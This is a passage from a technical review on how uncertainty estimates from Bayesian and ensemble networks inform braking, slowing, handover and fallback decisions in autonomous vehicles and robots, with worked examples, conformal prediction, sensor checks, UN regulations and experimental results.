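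The ACDC dataset (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) covers physical conditions with 4,006 road images taken in fog, rain, snow or at night, each paired with a picture of the same place in normal conditions. The annotators also marked regions whose content is unclear in the image taken in poor conditions. Researchers can use these marks to check whether a network is uncertain where a person would be, which ordinary labels don't allow. The paired images don't match exactly because cars and pedestrians moved between shots.

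No benchmark reproduces a particular camera behind a particular windscreen, so engineers can simulate a wide range of corruptions and check the results with a smaller physical test. An engineer can film the same static scene with a clean lens, then with water, dust or a bright lamp, and run the full procedure on both the real and the simulated versions. If the methods rank in the same order and their calibration errors are similar at the same loss of accuracy, the engineer can place some trust in the simulated results. Otherwise, the engineer should rely on the physical recordings.

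### Inputs that someone has altered on purpose

An attacker can make a network misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. These changes differ from ordinary corruption because the attacker chooses them to exploit the network's weaknesses. Early work gave some hope that Bayesian networks would resist them. Carbone and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under idealised conditions with unlimited data and an exact posterior, the directions in which an attacker would change the image to fool each individual network cancel out when averaged across the networks.

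In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), however, Feng and colleagues tested Bayesian networks with several modern approximations, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and found them highly vulnerable to attack. Uncertainty didn't reliably flag the altered images either, and the team traced some of the earlier favourable results to testing mistakes. An attacker who knows that a system checks its uncertainty can look for changes that keep that uncertainty low. High scores on fog and noise are therefore no evidence of protection against attack, which needs its own defences and tests.

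## Turning uncertainty into a decision to slow down, stop or hand over

A network's uncertainty makes a vehicle safer only if some rule turns it into an action. The most basic rule compares costs. Let p be the probability of an obstacle ahead, c the cost of hitting it and s the cost of slowing down. Driving on has an expected cost of pc. If slowing down prevents the crash, it costs s whether or not the obstacle is real. The vehicle should therefore slow down when

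pc > s, which is the same as p > s/c

Suppose slowing down has a loss of 1 and a crash has a loss of 1,000, so the car slows down when the probability of an obstacle exceeds 0.001. If a standard network gives a probability of 0.0001, the expected loss from a crash is 0.1, and the car drives on. With a Bayesian network, nine of ten sampled networks might give 0.0001 and the other 0.6. Their average is about 0.06, so the expected loss is about 60, and the car slows down.

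The averaged prediction is still "empty road" with 94% confidence, so a system that reacts only when confidence drops below 90% would miss this case. The rule also depends on very small probabilities, which are hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that a stated probability of 0.001 is not too low, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent frames, all without an obstacle.

Slowing down rarely removes all the risk, and a vehicle usually has more than two options. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the cost of a crash grows with the square of the speed. On that assumption, a crash at half speed has a cost of 250 instead of 1,000. If stopping has a cost of 20, because another driver may run into the stationary car, the expected costs are 1,000p at full speed, 1 + 250p at half speed and 20 for stopping. Half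 speed is the best choice when p is between 0.0013 and 0.076. At p = 0.06, for example, the expected costs are 60, 16 and 20.

### Does disagreement deserve its own penalty?

Ten networks that all give 0.06 lead to the same decision as the nine-to-one split, because both average 0.06 and expected loss depends only on the average. If the sampled networks represent the posterior well, adding a penalty for their disagreement counts the same uncertainty twice.

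Kahn and colleagues did add such a penalty, but they averaged logits rather than probabilities. Their estimate of the collision probability is

σ(mean logit + λ × standard deviation of the logit)

where σ is the logistic function and λ sets the degree of caution. They worked with logits because probabilities near zero hide the spread. In the example, the mean logit corresponds to a probability of only 0.00026, so without a penalty the car would drive on. With λ = 1 the estimate rises to 0.0047 and the car slows down. Much of what the penalty does here is to restore the influence of the dissenting network, which averaging the logits had nearly removed. Averaging the probabilities keeps that influence without a penalty.

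A better argument for the penalty is that approximate posteriors are often too narrow. But inflating the spread can't help when the sampled networks all agree on a wrong answer. It also fails when the sample happens to miss the networks that disagree. If 5% of the posterior's networks would give 0.6, ten draws will miss them all about 60% of the time, leaving no disagreement to penalise.

The experiments give little support to a general penalty on uncertainty. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, penalised ensemble disagreement in a simulated robot that steered by lidar among moving obstacles. Collisions rose from 26% of runs without the penalty to 34% with the strongest one. Disagreement was high where the robot's next state was hard to predict, which had little to do with how close it was to an obstacle. A small network trained on past collisions cut the rate to 14%, and a penalty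 on short predicted lidar distances cut it to 1%. The result may not carry over to a classifier in fog, because the disagreement was about motion rather than what a camera image showed. Wang's advice to measure how well a signal predicts collisions before giving it any control still applies. Disagreement predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.97 for the trained network.

Extra caution may still help if it is limited to the immediate future. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) used recorded drives to compare planning by average cost with planning for the worst of several predicted futures. The collision rate was 0.17% when the planner used only averages, 0.07% when it used the worst case for the first second, and 0.19% when it used the worst case for all three seconds of the plan.

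### Time to collision, minus an allowance

Many controllers work with time to collision, the time until impact if nothing changes speed or direction. A camera can estimate it from how fast an object grows in the image. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) gives the simplest formula:

time to collision = Δt / (h_new / h_old − 1)

Here Δt is the time between two frames and h is the height of the box around the object. At ten frames per second, growth from 40 to 41 pixels gives an estimate of 4 seconds, and growth from 40 to 42 gives 2 seconds. Fog or blur can easily cause a one-pixel error, which in this case halves the estimate.

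A common rule allows for such errors by stopping when

mean time to collision − β × standard deviation < margin

With a mean of 3.0 seconds, β = 2 and a margin of 2 seconds, the vehicle continues if the standard deviation is 0.3 seconds, because the mean minus β standard deviations is 2.4 seconds. If the standard deviation is 0.9 seconds, the result is 1.2 seconds and the vehicle stops. If the errors are Gaussian, β = 2 means stopping once the probability of being inside the margin exceeds 2.3%. If being inside the margin always led to a crash, this threshold would match a cost ratio of about 1 to 44 between stopping and crashing. A ratio of 1 to 1,000 would need a β of about 3.1.

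The standard deviation should include both data and model uncertainty, as it does for the ensemble in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025). Suppose the mean is 2.8 seconds, the members' means differ with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each member predicts a standard deviation of 0.4. If only the disagreement between members is counted, subtracting two standard deviations gives 2.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.4 seconds, and the vehicle continues. With both sources included, the standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.45, so the same calculation gives 1.9 seconds, and the vehicle stops.

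The rule responds the same way whether an outlying prediction is earlier or later than the rest. If nine networks predict 3.3 seconds and one predicts 0.3, the mean is 3.0, the standard deviation is 0.9 and the vehicle stops. If nine predict 2.7 and one predicts 5.7, the mean and standard deviation are the same, so the vehicle also stops, although no network predicts a collision inside the margin. The formula also gives infinity for an object that isn't growing, so one sampled network can make the mean infinite. Averaging the inverse of the time avoids this. No version of the rule can react to an object that the detector has missed.

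*Anticipatory Navigation in Crowds by Probabilistic Prediction of Pedestrian Future Movements* (2020) avoids the problems with the mean by defining time to collision as the first moment when the collision probability exceeds a set limit. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested several scores from ensembles of five driving networks. The variance of the planned end point predicted collisions only slightly better than chance. Mean clearance minus one standard deviation did much better, and the share of members that predicted a collision had the best average precision of the ensemble scores.

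The time margin has to suit the machine's speed and braking distance. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* (2026) uses 1 second for a walking robot that moves at about 1 metre per second, which leaves it about a metre to react. The earlier car, travelling at 30 metres per second, needs 64 metres to brake, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at full speed. A 2-second margin is therefore too short even if the brakes respond instantly. The tolerated probability of collision should also fall as speed rises, as it does in *Safe Speed Control and Collision Probability Estimation Under Ego-Pose Uncertainty* (2020). The expected-cost rule implies the same if faster crashes do more harm.

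### Thresholds from clean data

Engineers often lack labelled images of every fault, so they set the alarm threshold from clean ones. They might compute the uncertainty of 1,000 clean frames and choose the value that only 50 of them exceed. This fixes the false alarm rate at about 5% on similar frames, but doesn't show how many bad frames the alarm will detect.

In *Self-Assessment and Robust Anomaly Detection with Bayesian Deep Learning*, Carannante, Dera and colleagues based one threshold on the average variance of correctly classified clean images and another on the variance at which added noise first made a significant difference. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the alarm for Monte Carlo dropout flagged 51% of the wrong answers and 46% of the right ones, making it nearly useless for finding errors. Their own method, which passes means and covariances through the network, flagged 90% of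 the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones. That is far better, but a vehicle that braked at every alarm would still brake on almost a third of the corrupted frames it had classified correctly.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction also sets a threshold from labelled data, but it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes that should contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The engineer takes n calibration images that the network was not trained on and gives each the score

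score = 1 − probability of the correct class

For a permitted error rate α, the threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. With n = 99 images and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new image contains every class whose probability is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.8 and the network gives "vehicle" 65%, "pedestrian" 25% and "empty road" 10%, the set is "vehicle or pedestrian". A cautious controller could slow down whenever the set includes "pedestrian" or is empty.

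The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new image and the calibration images were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This holds for both standard and Bayesian networks, even if they are poorly calibrated.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all images. If fog makes up 2% of driving, the prediction sets could miss the right class in every foggy image and still meet the guarantee by including it in 91.8% of the others. Engineers can calibrate separately on pedestrians, but a strict target requires many pedestrian images. A permitted miss rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of images and the set has to include every class.

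The guarantee requires exchangeability, which fails when the calibration images are clean and the new ones are corrupted. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) calibrated for 90% coverage on clean ImageNet images and tested on corrupted ones. The table gives results at the highest corruption severity, with the last column calculated by subtraction.

| Corruption | Set contains the right class | Set is empty | Set has only wrong classes |
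|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 74.6% | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| Fog | 36.0% | 26.4% | 37.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 9.6% | 54.5% | 35.9% |
| Reduced contrast | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% |

An empty set is a useful warning because it means that no class was probable enough to include. Under reduced contrast, most failures produce an empty set. In fog, fewer than half do, and more than a third of the images get a plausible-looking set that leaves out the right class. Even at the middle level of fog, only 62.9% of the sets contained the right class.

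Under milder shifts, overall results can hide failures in particular classes. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, used photographs to calibrate models that match images to text, then tested them on sketches. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right class, was about 86% overall but zero for the worst classes. Raising the target coverage to 99.9% lifted one model's worst class to only 31%, and its sets then listed 453 of the 1,000 classes on average.

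Some versions of conformal prediction allow for a shift between the calibration data and new data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that these versions kept higher coverage than the plain method on corrupted ImageNet images. But the engineer has to decide in advance how large a shift to allow for. A strong enough corruption will exceed any fixed allowance, and a larger allowance makes the prediction sets larger.

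The same problem affects predicted quantities such as time to collision, for which conformal methods produce an interval instead of a set. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, none of which were image datasets. Under the strongest shifts, the 95% intervals of the 11 methods that never abstained contained the true value in only 40% to 75% of cases on average. The other method, which weights calibration examples by their similarity to the new data, produced intervals that remained mostly reliable, but it abstained on 85% of the points. A vehicle would need a fallback for each abstention.

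Lawal and colleagues also found that coverage on new engines fell by up to 6 points, even without a shift, when they drew calibration data at random from all engine readings instead of setting aside whole engines. This mistake is easy to make with video. Frames from one drive are related, as readings from one engine are, so calibration data need to be split by whole drives, just like test data.

### Rare faults and frequent alarms

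An alarm that detects most corrupted frames can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is corrupted, and the alarm detects 95% of corrupted frames and sounds falsely on 5% of clean ones. A million frames would include 1,000 corrupted ones, which cause 950 alarms, and 999,000 clean ones, which cause 49,950. Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or 1.9%, are right. At 30 frames per second, the car gets about three false alarms every two seconds. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%.

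A 1.9% chance of corruption justifies slowing down only if corruption is likely enough to cause a crash. If driving on with a corrupted frame causes a crash one time in 100, the crash probability after an alarm is about 0.0002, below the threshold of 0.001 from the first example. If it causes a crash one time in ten, the probability is 0.0019 and the car should slow down.

Corrupted frames also tend to occur one after another. Inside a fog bank, where perhaps half the frames are unreadable, the same alarm is right 95% of the time. A system can therefore improve its estimate with information such as a weather report or the position of the sun.

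Earlier frames also help detect corruption. Each alarm multiplies the odds of corruption by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each frame without an alarm divides them by 19. The odds start at 1 to 999, so the probability of corruption is 1.9% after one alarm, 27% after two in a row and 87% after three. Waiting for the third alarm instead of acting on the first adds only 67 milliseconds, or 2 metres of travel at 30 metres per second.

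This calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which they seldom are. A shadow that causes a false alarm will probably cause another a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose 80% of false alarms are followed by another in the next frame. Each further alarm then multiplies the odds that the alarm is real by at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, and after three alarms the probability is still below 3%. Engineers therefore have to measure how long false alarms last on clean drives before deciding how many frames to combine.

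A vehicle that repeatedly decides whether to brake can also alternate between braking and driving on. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) compared two traffic prediction methods by using each to decide whether to brake at four successive moments, with a threshold of 10% collision probability. Both missed about a third of the collisions, but one changed its decision an average of 0.20 times per scene, while the other changed its decision 0.49 times and had twice the false alarm rate. A simple remedy is to use two thresholds. For example, the car could start braking at 10% and stop braking only when the probability is below 5%.

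### Handing over, slowing down or stopping

A human driver can help when the camera is dirty and the windscreen is clear, but in dense fog the driver may see no more than the camera does. Handing over also takes time. If a driver who has been looking at a phone needs ten seconds to understand the situation, a car at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in that time. The car should therefore start slowing down when it issues the warning, before the driver responds. Drivers also learn to ignore warnings if false alarms are frequent.

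Slowing down is often better than stopping, because a car can keep its speed low enough to stop within the distance it can see. With 30 metres of visibility, a reaction time of half a second and a wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the highest such speed is 13.6 metres per second, or about 30 miles per hour.

Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous, especially in fog, when the drivers behind can't see well either. The penalty for stopping was 20 in the earlier example. For a slow warehouse robot, the penalty might be 2, and stopping would then be better than half speed whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeded 0.004. On a foggy motorway it might be 200, and the car should stop in its lane only if the probability exceeded about 0.8. The fallback therefore has to depend on where the vehicle is, and a few more seconds of driving with poor vision may be justified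 if the car can reach the hard shoulder.

### Checking the sensor, and adding another

A program can look for many sensor faults without using the classifier. It can count the pixels at maximum brightness to detect glare, or measure the sharpness of edges to detect fog or a dirty lens. A dead pixel gives exactly the same value in every frame, while a working one fluctuates slightly even when the scene is still. These checks take little computation, and they work even if every sampled network makes the same confident mistake. But they don't show whether the damage matters. Glare in the sky may be harmless, while a small smear can hide a pedestrian. A blank white wall can also trigger the fog check.

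Other checks detect contradictions in the output. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a system that searches for missed objects by comparing the two views of a stereo camera and by tracking objects over time. If a pedestrian disappears between two frames, the detector has probably failed. Another system in the paper uses lidar to find the edges of the road and check what a camera network has labelled as road. The paper also notes that different uncertainty measures respond to different kinds of sensor damage, which is a reason not to rely on a single one.

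A second kind of sensor can provide evidence that the camera's pixels don't contain. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. But fog degrades both sensors, so their errors are correlated. If 2% of driving is in fog, and each sensor then independently misses 40% of pedestrians, both miss 16% of them in fog, which is about 1 in 300 over all driving. Radar is a better second sensor in fog because its longer waves pass through the droplets, although it gives a coarser picture.

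The vehicle also needs a rule for when its two sensors disagree. If it brakes when either one detects an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both detect one, false alarms become rare, but a single blinded sensor can make it miss an obstacle. When a crash is far worse than a delay, the expected-cost rule favours braking on one sensor's detection, unless that sensor gives so many false alarms that a detection is only weak evidence of an obstacle.

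### What the rules for road vehicles require

Industry standards divide these faults by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed camera. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design is not good enough, as when a working camera faces low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

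The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, use credible test environments, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance in service. China is also preparing more detailed mandatory national standards (*China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, Xinhua, 2026).

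The UN rules rely on a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, stresses that the draft sets no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. An engineer who uses a Bayesian network would therefore have to justify the alarm threshold with evidence, including evidence from bad weather if the vehicle is to drive in it.

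Amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, also require manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, whether by a fallback, redundancy, different kinds of system or switching off automated functions. If the design relies on a person to take over, the system must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must enter a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state (AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*).

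A vehicle that reaches that state may still have stopped somewhere unsafe. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE pointed out that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that completed its fallback but stopped in an unsafe place, or define what an unsafe place was (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). If the final rules keep this gap, regulators could collect years of data on vehicles that failed to stop but very little on those that stopped in live traffic.

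## Judging whether robots and vehicles behave more safely

A network's uncertainty can rise before a crash without preventing it, because the vehicle may react too late or do something more dangerous. Engineers therefore have to measure what a vehicle does when it acts on that uncertainty. Most studies that measure this use simulators, and many test unfamiliar roads or difficult traffic. Few test corrupted sensor data, such as images degraded by fog or glare.

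In an open-loop test, a network makes a plan for each frame of a recorded drive, and a program compares the plan with where other road users went. The plan doesn't affect later frames. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle carries out each plan, so its next camera image depends on where the plan took it, and errors can build up.

Open-loop results can make severe damage look harmless, because each new plan starts from the human driver's recorded position. When *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) gave its driving network blank camera images, the collision rate of its plans rose from 0.09% to 1.83%, so about 98% of the plans still avoided a collision.

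### Driving with a damaged camera or lidar

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, ran closed-loop tests of a simulated car with a damaged camera, a damaged lidar or both. Their network is standard rather than Bayesian, but it learns to output a variance for each part of the camera image and the lidar scan.

During training, a program adds damage such as mud on the lens, flare or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view. It also records how badly it has damaged each pixel, on a scale M from 0 to 1. Training then pushes the variance towards this target:

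variance on damaged input = variance on clean input × exp(αM)

With α = 3, one of the values the team used, the target variance for a half-damaged pixel is 4.5 times the clean variance, and for a destroyed pixel it is 20 times. The network gives less weight to features from high-variance areas and shifts weight between the camera and the lidar.

The team tested it on 36 routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with damage in every frame. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. The main baseline, TransFuser, combines the same two sensors without estimating their reliability.

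| Damaged sensor | Driving score: TransFuser | Driving score: variance weighting | Infraction factor: TransFuser | Infraction factor: variance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

With a damaged camera, the car completed 91% of the average route, against 85% for TransFuser, so it did not gain its higher score by stopping early. But the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 7 points across the three runs, so the gains are only 1.7 to 2.6 standard errors. The evidence is fairly good, mainly because all three gains are in the same direction.

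Some of the improvement may come from training on the same 13 kinds of damage used in the driving test, although the test used new routes and random seeds. The comparison also tests each single-sensor network only with damage to its own sensor, so it doesn't show whether a car could do as well by ignoring the broken sensor and driving with the healthy one.

Twelve kinds of damage raised the variance to at least 3.2 times its level on clean data, but a shift in the camera's colours raised it to only 1.1 times that level. When both sensors were damaged, the network gave more weight to the camera's features as the damage got worse, because the lidar's variance rose more. Shifting weight between the sensors doesn't help when neither is reliable. The network also outputs an overall uncertainty for the planned path, which could trigger a stop, but Tao and colleagues leave that decision to a separate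 controller.

### Braking when a collision looks likely

A closed-loop test in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* included braking. The researchers added a monitor to UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a planned path. The monitor is a small network that estimates the probability that the plan will cause a collision, using UniAD's internal data and its predicted paths for other road users. The researchers trained the monitor on earlier plans, each labelled by whether it led to a collision.

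In simulated scenes rendered from real recordings, the car braked to a stop whenever the estimated risk was high. This cut the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. But the scenes were designed to be dangerous, and about half of the samples preceded a collision, so there was little opportunity for false alarms. With a threshold that detected half the collisions, 95% of the alarms were correct. On ordinary recorded drives, where 8% of the plans counted as collisions, the share was 63%. It would be lower still in everyday traffic, where collisions are much rarer.

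The same team used those recorded drives to compare how well the monitor and measures of disagreement ranked plans that led to a collision above plans that did not.

| Risk score for UniAD's plans | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spread of planned paths under Monte Carlo dropout | 64.0% |
| Overlap between the plan and other road users' predicted paths | 78.6% |
| The same overlap check, voted on by five networks | 81.5% |
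| Monitor trained on collisions | 90.3% |

Using five networks instead of one added about three points. With VAD, another driving network, the vote did slightly worse than the single check, at 70.0% against 71.6%. The five networks differed only in the second stage of their training, so they were probably more alike than fully separate ones would be. Even so, a monitor trained on the relevant errors predicted collisions much better than the extra networks did.

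### When the fallback does more harm than the error

An accurate uncertainty measure can still make driving worse if the fallback it triggers is poor. *Centaur* (2025) reports that triggering a fallback lowered the driving score, which combines safety with progress and comfort, for every uncertainty measure tested. The best measure caught 62.8% of the failures, but it also triggered the fallback most often, and the car scored lower than with a less accurate measure. The team attributes the lower scores to fallback paths that were too conservative.

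An alarm that switches from a planner to a fallback can lower the average score if it sounds too often in scenes the planner handles well. In a made-up example, the planner fails in 10% of scenes, scoring 0, and scores 90 in the rest, for an average of 81. The fallback always scores 50. An alarm that catches 63% of the failures but also sounds in 20% of the good scenes lowers the average to 77. If it sounds in only 5% of the good scenes, the average rises to 82. The alarm lowers the average once its false alarm rate exceeds about 9%, though a better fallback would raise that limit.

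The team got better results when it used the uncertainty to adjust the network's weights during driving instead of switching to a fallback. The adjustment can still fail when the original prediction is wrong but has high confidence.

### Does uncertainty rise before failures?

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) gives some of the strongest evidence that Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty can predict driving failures. The researchers sorted about 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by uncertainty and counted a drive as failed if the car crashed, left the road or didn't finish. The failure rate was 1.0% in the least uncertain group and 15.0% in the most uncertain. A simple formula fitted to other drives converted the uncertainty into a failure probability with a calibration error of 1.4 percentage points.

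A rule that stopped the car in the most uncertain tenth of drives would still usually stop it needlessly, since 85% of those drives ended without a failure. If the failure rate rose evenly across the ten groups, that tenth would contain about 19% of all failures. The result concerns difficult traffic, so it doesn't show that dropout works as well when the lens is dirty.

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the 100 moments when the model was most uncertain in a closed-loop CARLA test. In 83 of them the car was interacting with other road users, and in the other 17 the team could see no clear cause. Seven of the 100 involved collisions, and nine more involved other unsafe behaviour, such as cutting across traffic. Extra care would have made sense at most of these moments, but an emergency stop would usually have been unnecessary.

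In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a simulated car learned by trial and error and received expert advice when its uncertainty was high. The best version, which measured uncertainty by the worst outcomes the network predicted, had a success rate 5 to 7% higher than the same kind of learning without advice. Using data uncertainty as a safety guard after training also improved success in dense traffic.

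### Unfamiliar images need not be dangerous

A new carpet can make a corridor look unfamiliar to a robot without making it dangerous, and the robot can still crash into a wall it has seen many times. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this difference between unfamiliarity and danger matters. In its experiment, networks were trained on 53,018 recorded motions of a model car in one building and tested on 29,138 from another. Each motion consisted of a camera image and 16 steering commands, from which the network predicted when the car would collide.

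The car was to call for help under the earlier time-to-collision rule (mean minus β standard deviations), with a margin of two seconds. The standard network gives no standard deviation, so the team subtracted a fixed allowance from its prediction. Varying β or the allowance changed the share of time the car drove itself. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted.

| Method | New building, 50% autonomy | New building, 70% | New building, 90% | Training building, 90% |
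|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar images | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Standard network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 | 88.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 83.2 | 76.5 | 56.3 | 90.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 | 91.1 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 | 92.5 |

A bootstrap ensemble trains each of its networks on a different random resample of the data. In the new building at 90% autonomy, it would have failed to prevent 348 of every 1,000 crashes, 29% fewer than the standard network's 493. In the training building, the gap between the two was only about four percentage points. The other two Bayesian methods also beat the standard network at 90% autonomy but did worse than it at 50%.

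The detector of unfamiliar images averted 7.6% of crashes, which is worse than chance, since an alarm sounding at random 10% of the time would avert roughly 10%. This is possibly because a plain wall directly ahead is dangerous but produces a simple, familiar-looking image. Adding the detector's score to the standard network's rule reduced the share of crashes averted at 90% autonomy from 50.7% to 7.6%.

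McAllister and colleagues used the same image model, a variational autoencoder, in a different way. The model learns from images of the training building to compress each image into 32 numbers and rebuild it from those numbers. For a new image, it draws several plausible versions of the 32 numbers and rebuilds an image from each. The collision network then makes a prediction for every rebuilt image.

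If only the carpet is unfamiliar, the rebuilt pictures may differ in colour but still show the same walls and doors, so the collision predictions agree. An unfamiliar traffic cone might become a box in one picture and bare floor in another, so the predictions disagree. The uncertainty therefore rises mainly when the unfamiliar part affects the collision prediction.

At 50% autonomy, the compression step raised the share of crashes averted from 83.2% to 89.1% for Bayes by Backprop and from 89.6% to 91.4% for the ensemble. At 90% autonomy it brought no gain, and the ensemble's share fell slightly, from 65.2% to 64.0%. The step can also fail on unfamiliar images. If fog hides a door frame, every rebuilt picture may leave the frame out, and the predictions will then agree that the path is clear.

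All these figures assume that every intervention prevents the crash. The data were recordings, so nobody took control. If a person prevented only 70% of the crashes that triggered a call, the share of crashes prevented would fall from 65.2% to 46% with the ensemble and from 50.7% to 35% with the standard network. The ensemble would still prevent more crashes, but more than half would still happen. Even 70% may be optimistic for someone who isn't watching and gets only two seconds' warning.

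### A map that sent robots into glass walls

Giving a robot uncertainty estimates can also make it less safe. Verdoja, Lundell and Kyrki (2018), in *Deep Network Uncertainty Maps for Indoor Navigation*, worked with a robot whose lidar scans at a single height. The lidar does not detect glass walls and can miss table tops. They trained a network to use the lidar scan to estimate the true distance to the nearest obstacle, then built maps that combined these estimates with their uncertainty.

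In a simulated copy of the building, the robot planned 400 paths on each map, and the team counted how many would collide with glass, tables or benches.

| Map used for planning | Colliding paths out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary lidar map, no uncertainty | 23 |
| With Monte Carlo dropout | 76 |
| With uncertainty trained on actual errors, Gaussian | 71 |
| With uncertainty trained on actual errors, Laplace distribution | 0 |

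Dropout gave the planner misleading uncertainty estimates because their standard deviation followed the estimated distance instead of the error. In the earlier variance formula for dropout, doubling the output of every unit doubles both the prediction and its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is always 10% of the distance, it is 80 centimetres for an obstacle 8 metres away and only 5 centimetres for one half a metre away. Lidar beams pass through glass at any distance, so the lidar's errors don't shrink in the same way as obstacles get closer.

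The mapping program therefore treated almost every close-range estimate as certain, including wrong ones, and the map failed to mark tables and windows properly. The map also showed clear floor as uncertain, which probably pushed some paths away from safe routes.

There were still 71 collisions when a Gaussian was trained on the actual errors. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails, so it gives an error of more than four standard deviations a probability of about 1 in 290, compared with 1 in 16,000 for a Gaussian. A glass wall causes such rare, large errors, and the Laplace version fitted the errors in new recordings from the same building much better than the Gaussian did.

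The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the robot moved between 15 fixed points on a floor that was also in the training data. Those points allow only 210 different journeys, so some of the 400 must be repeats. The ordinary map also didn't use the distance network, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of better distance estimates from that of knowing their uncertainty.

### Slowing down and keeping clear

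Kahn and colleagues tested their 2017 speed rule on a real model car and a small quadrotor. They counted crashes while the robots were still learning, which is when uncertainty should help most. Over two training runs per setting, the car that used uncertainty had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second. By the end, both versions avoided collisions in almost 70% of their runs. Using uncertainty also reduced the quadrotor's fast crashes, but it took longer to approach its target speed.

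A robot can avoid fast crashes just by moving slowly, so the team replaced the uncertainty with a constant penalty in a simulated quadrotor. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety. A constant of 100 did, but the quadrotor then performed its task much worse. The uncertainty-based penalty balanced safety and task performance better, which suggests that the disagreement contained information about the surroundings. This control makes the result more convincing than the 13% from two runs.

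*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) tested conditions closer to sensor failure. A simulated robot had to avoid a single pedestrian using measurements of the person's position and speed, which were corrupted in ways that never occurred in training. Five networks, each run 20 times with dropout, predicted collisions, and the robot preferred directions for which the predictions agreed. The baseline did not take disagreement between predictions into account.

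| Measurements | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | About the same |
| Random noise | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Speed missing | 1.37 | Fewer |
| One in five observations missing | 1.93 | About the same |
| Position missing | 2.41 | Fewer |

Missing observations raised the uncertainty to more than five times its normal level but did not reduce collisions. Noise raised it far less, yet the robot benefited from the increase. The size of an increase in uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help.

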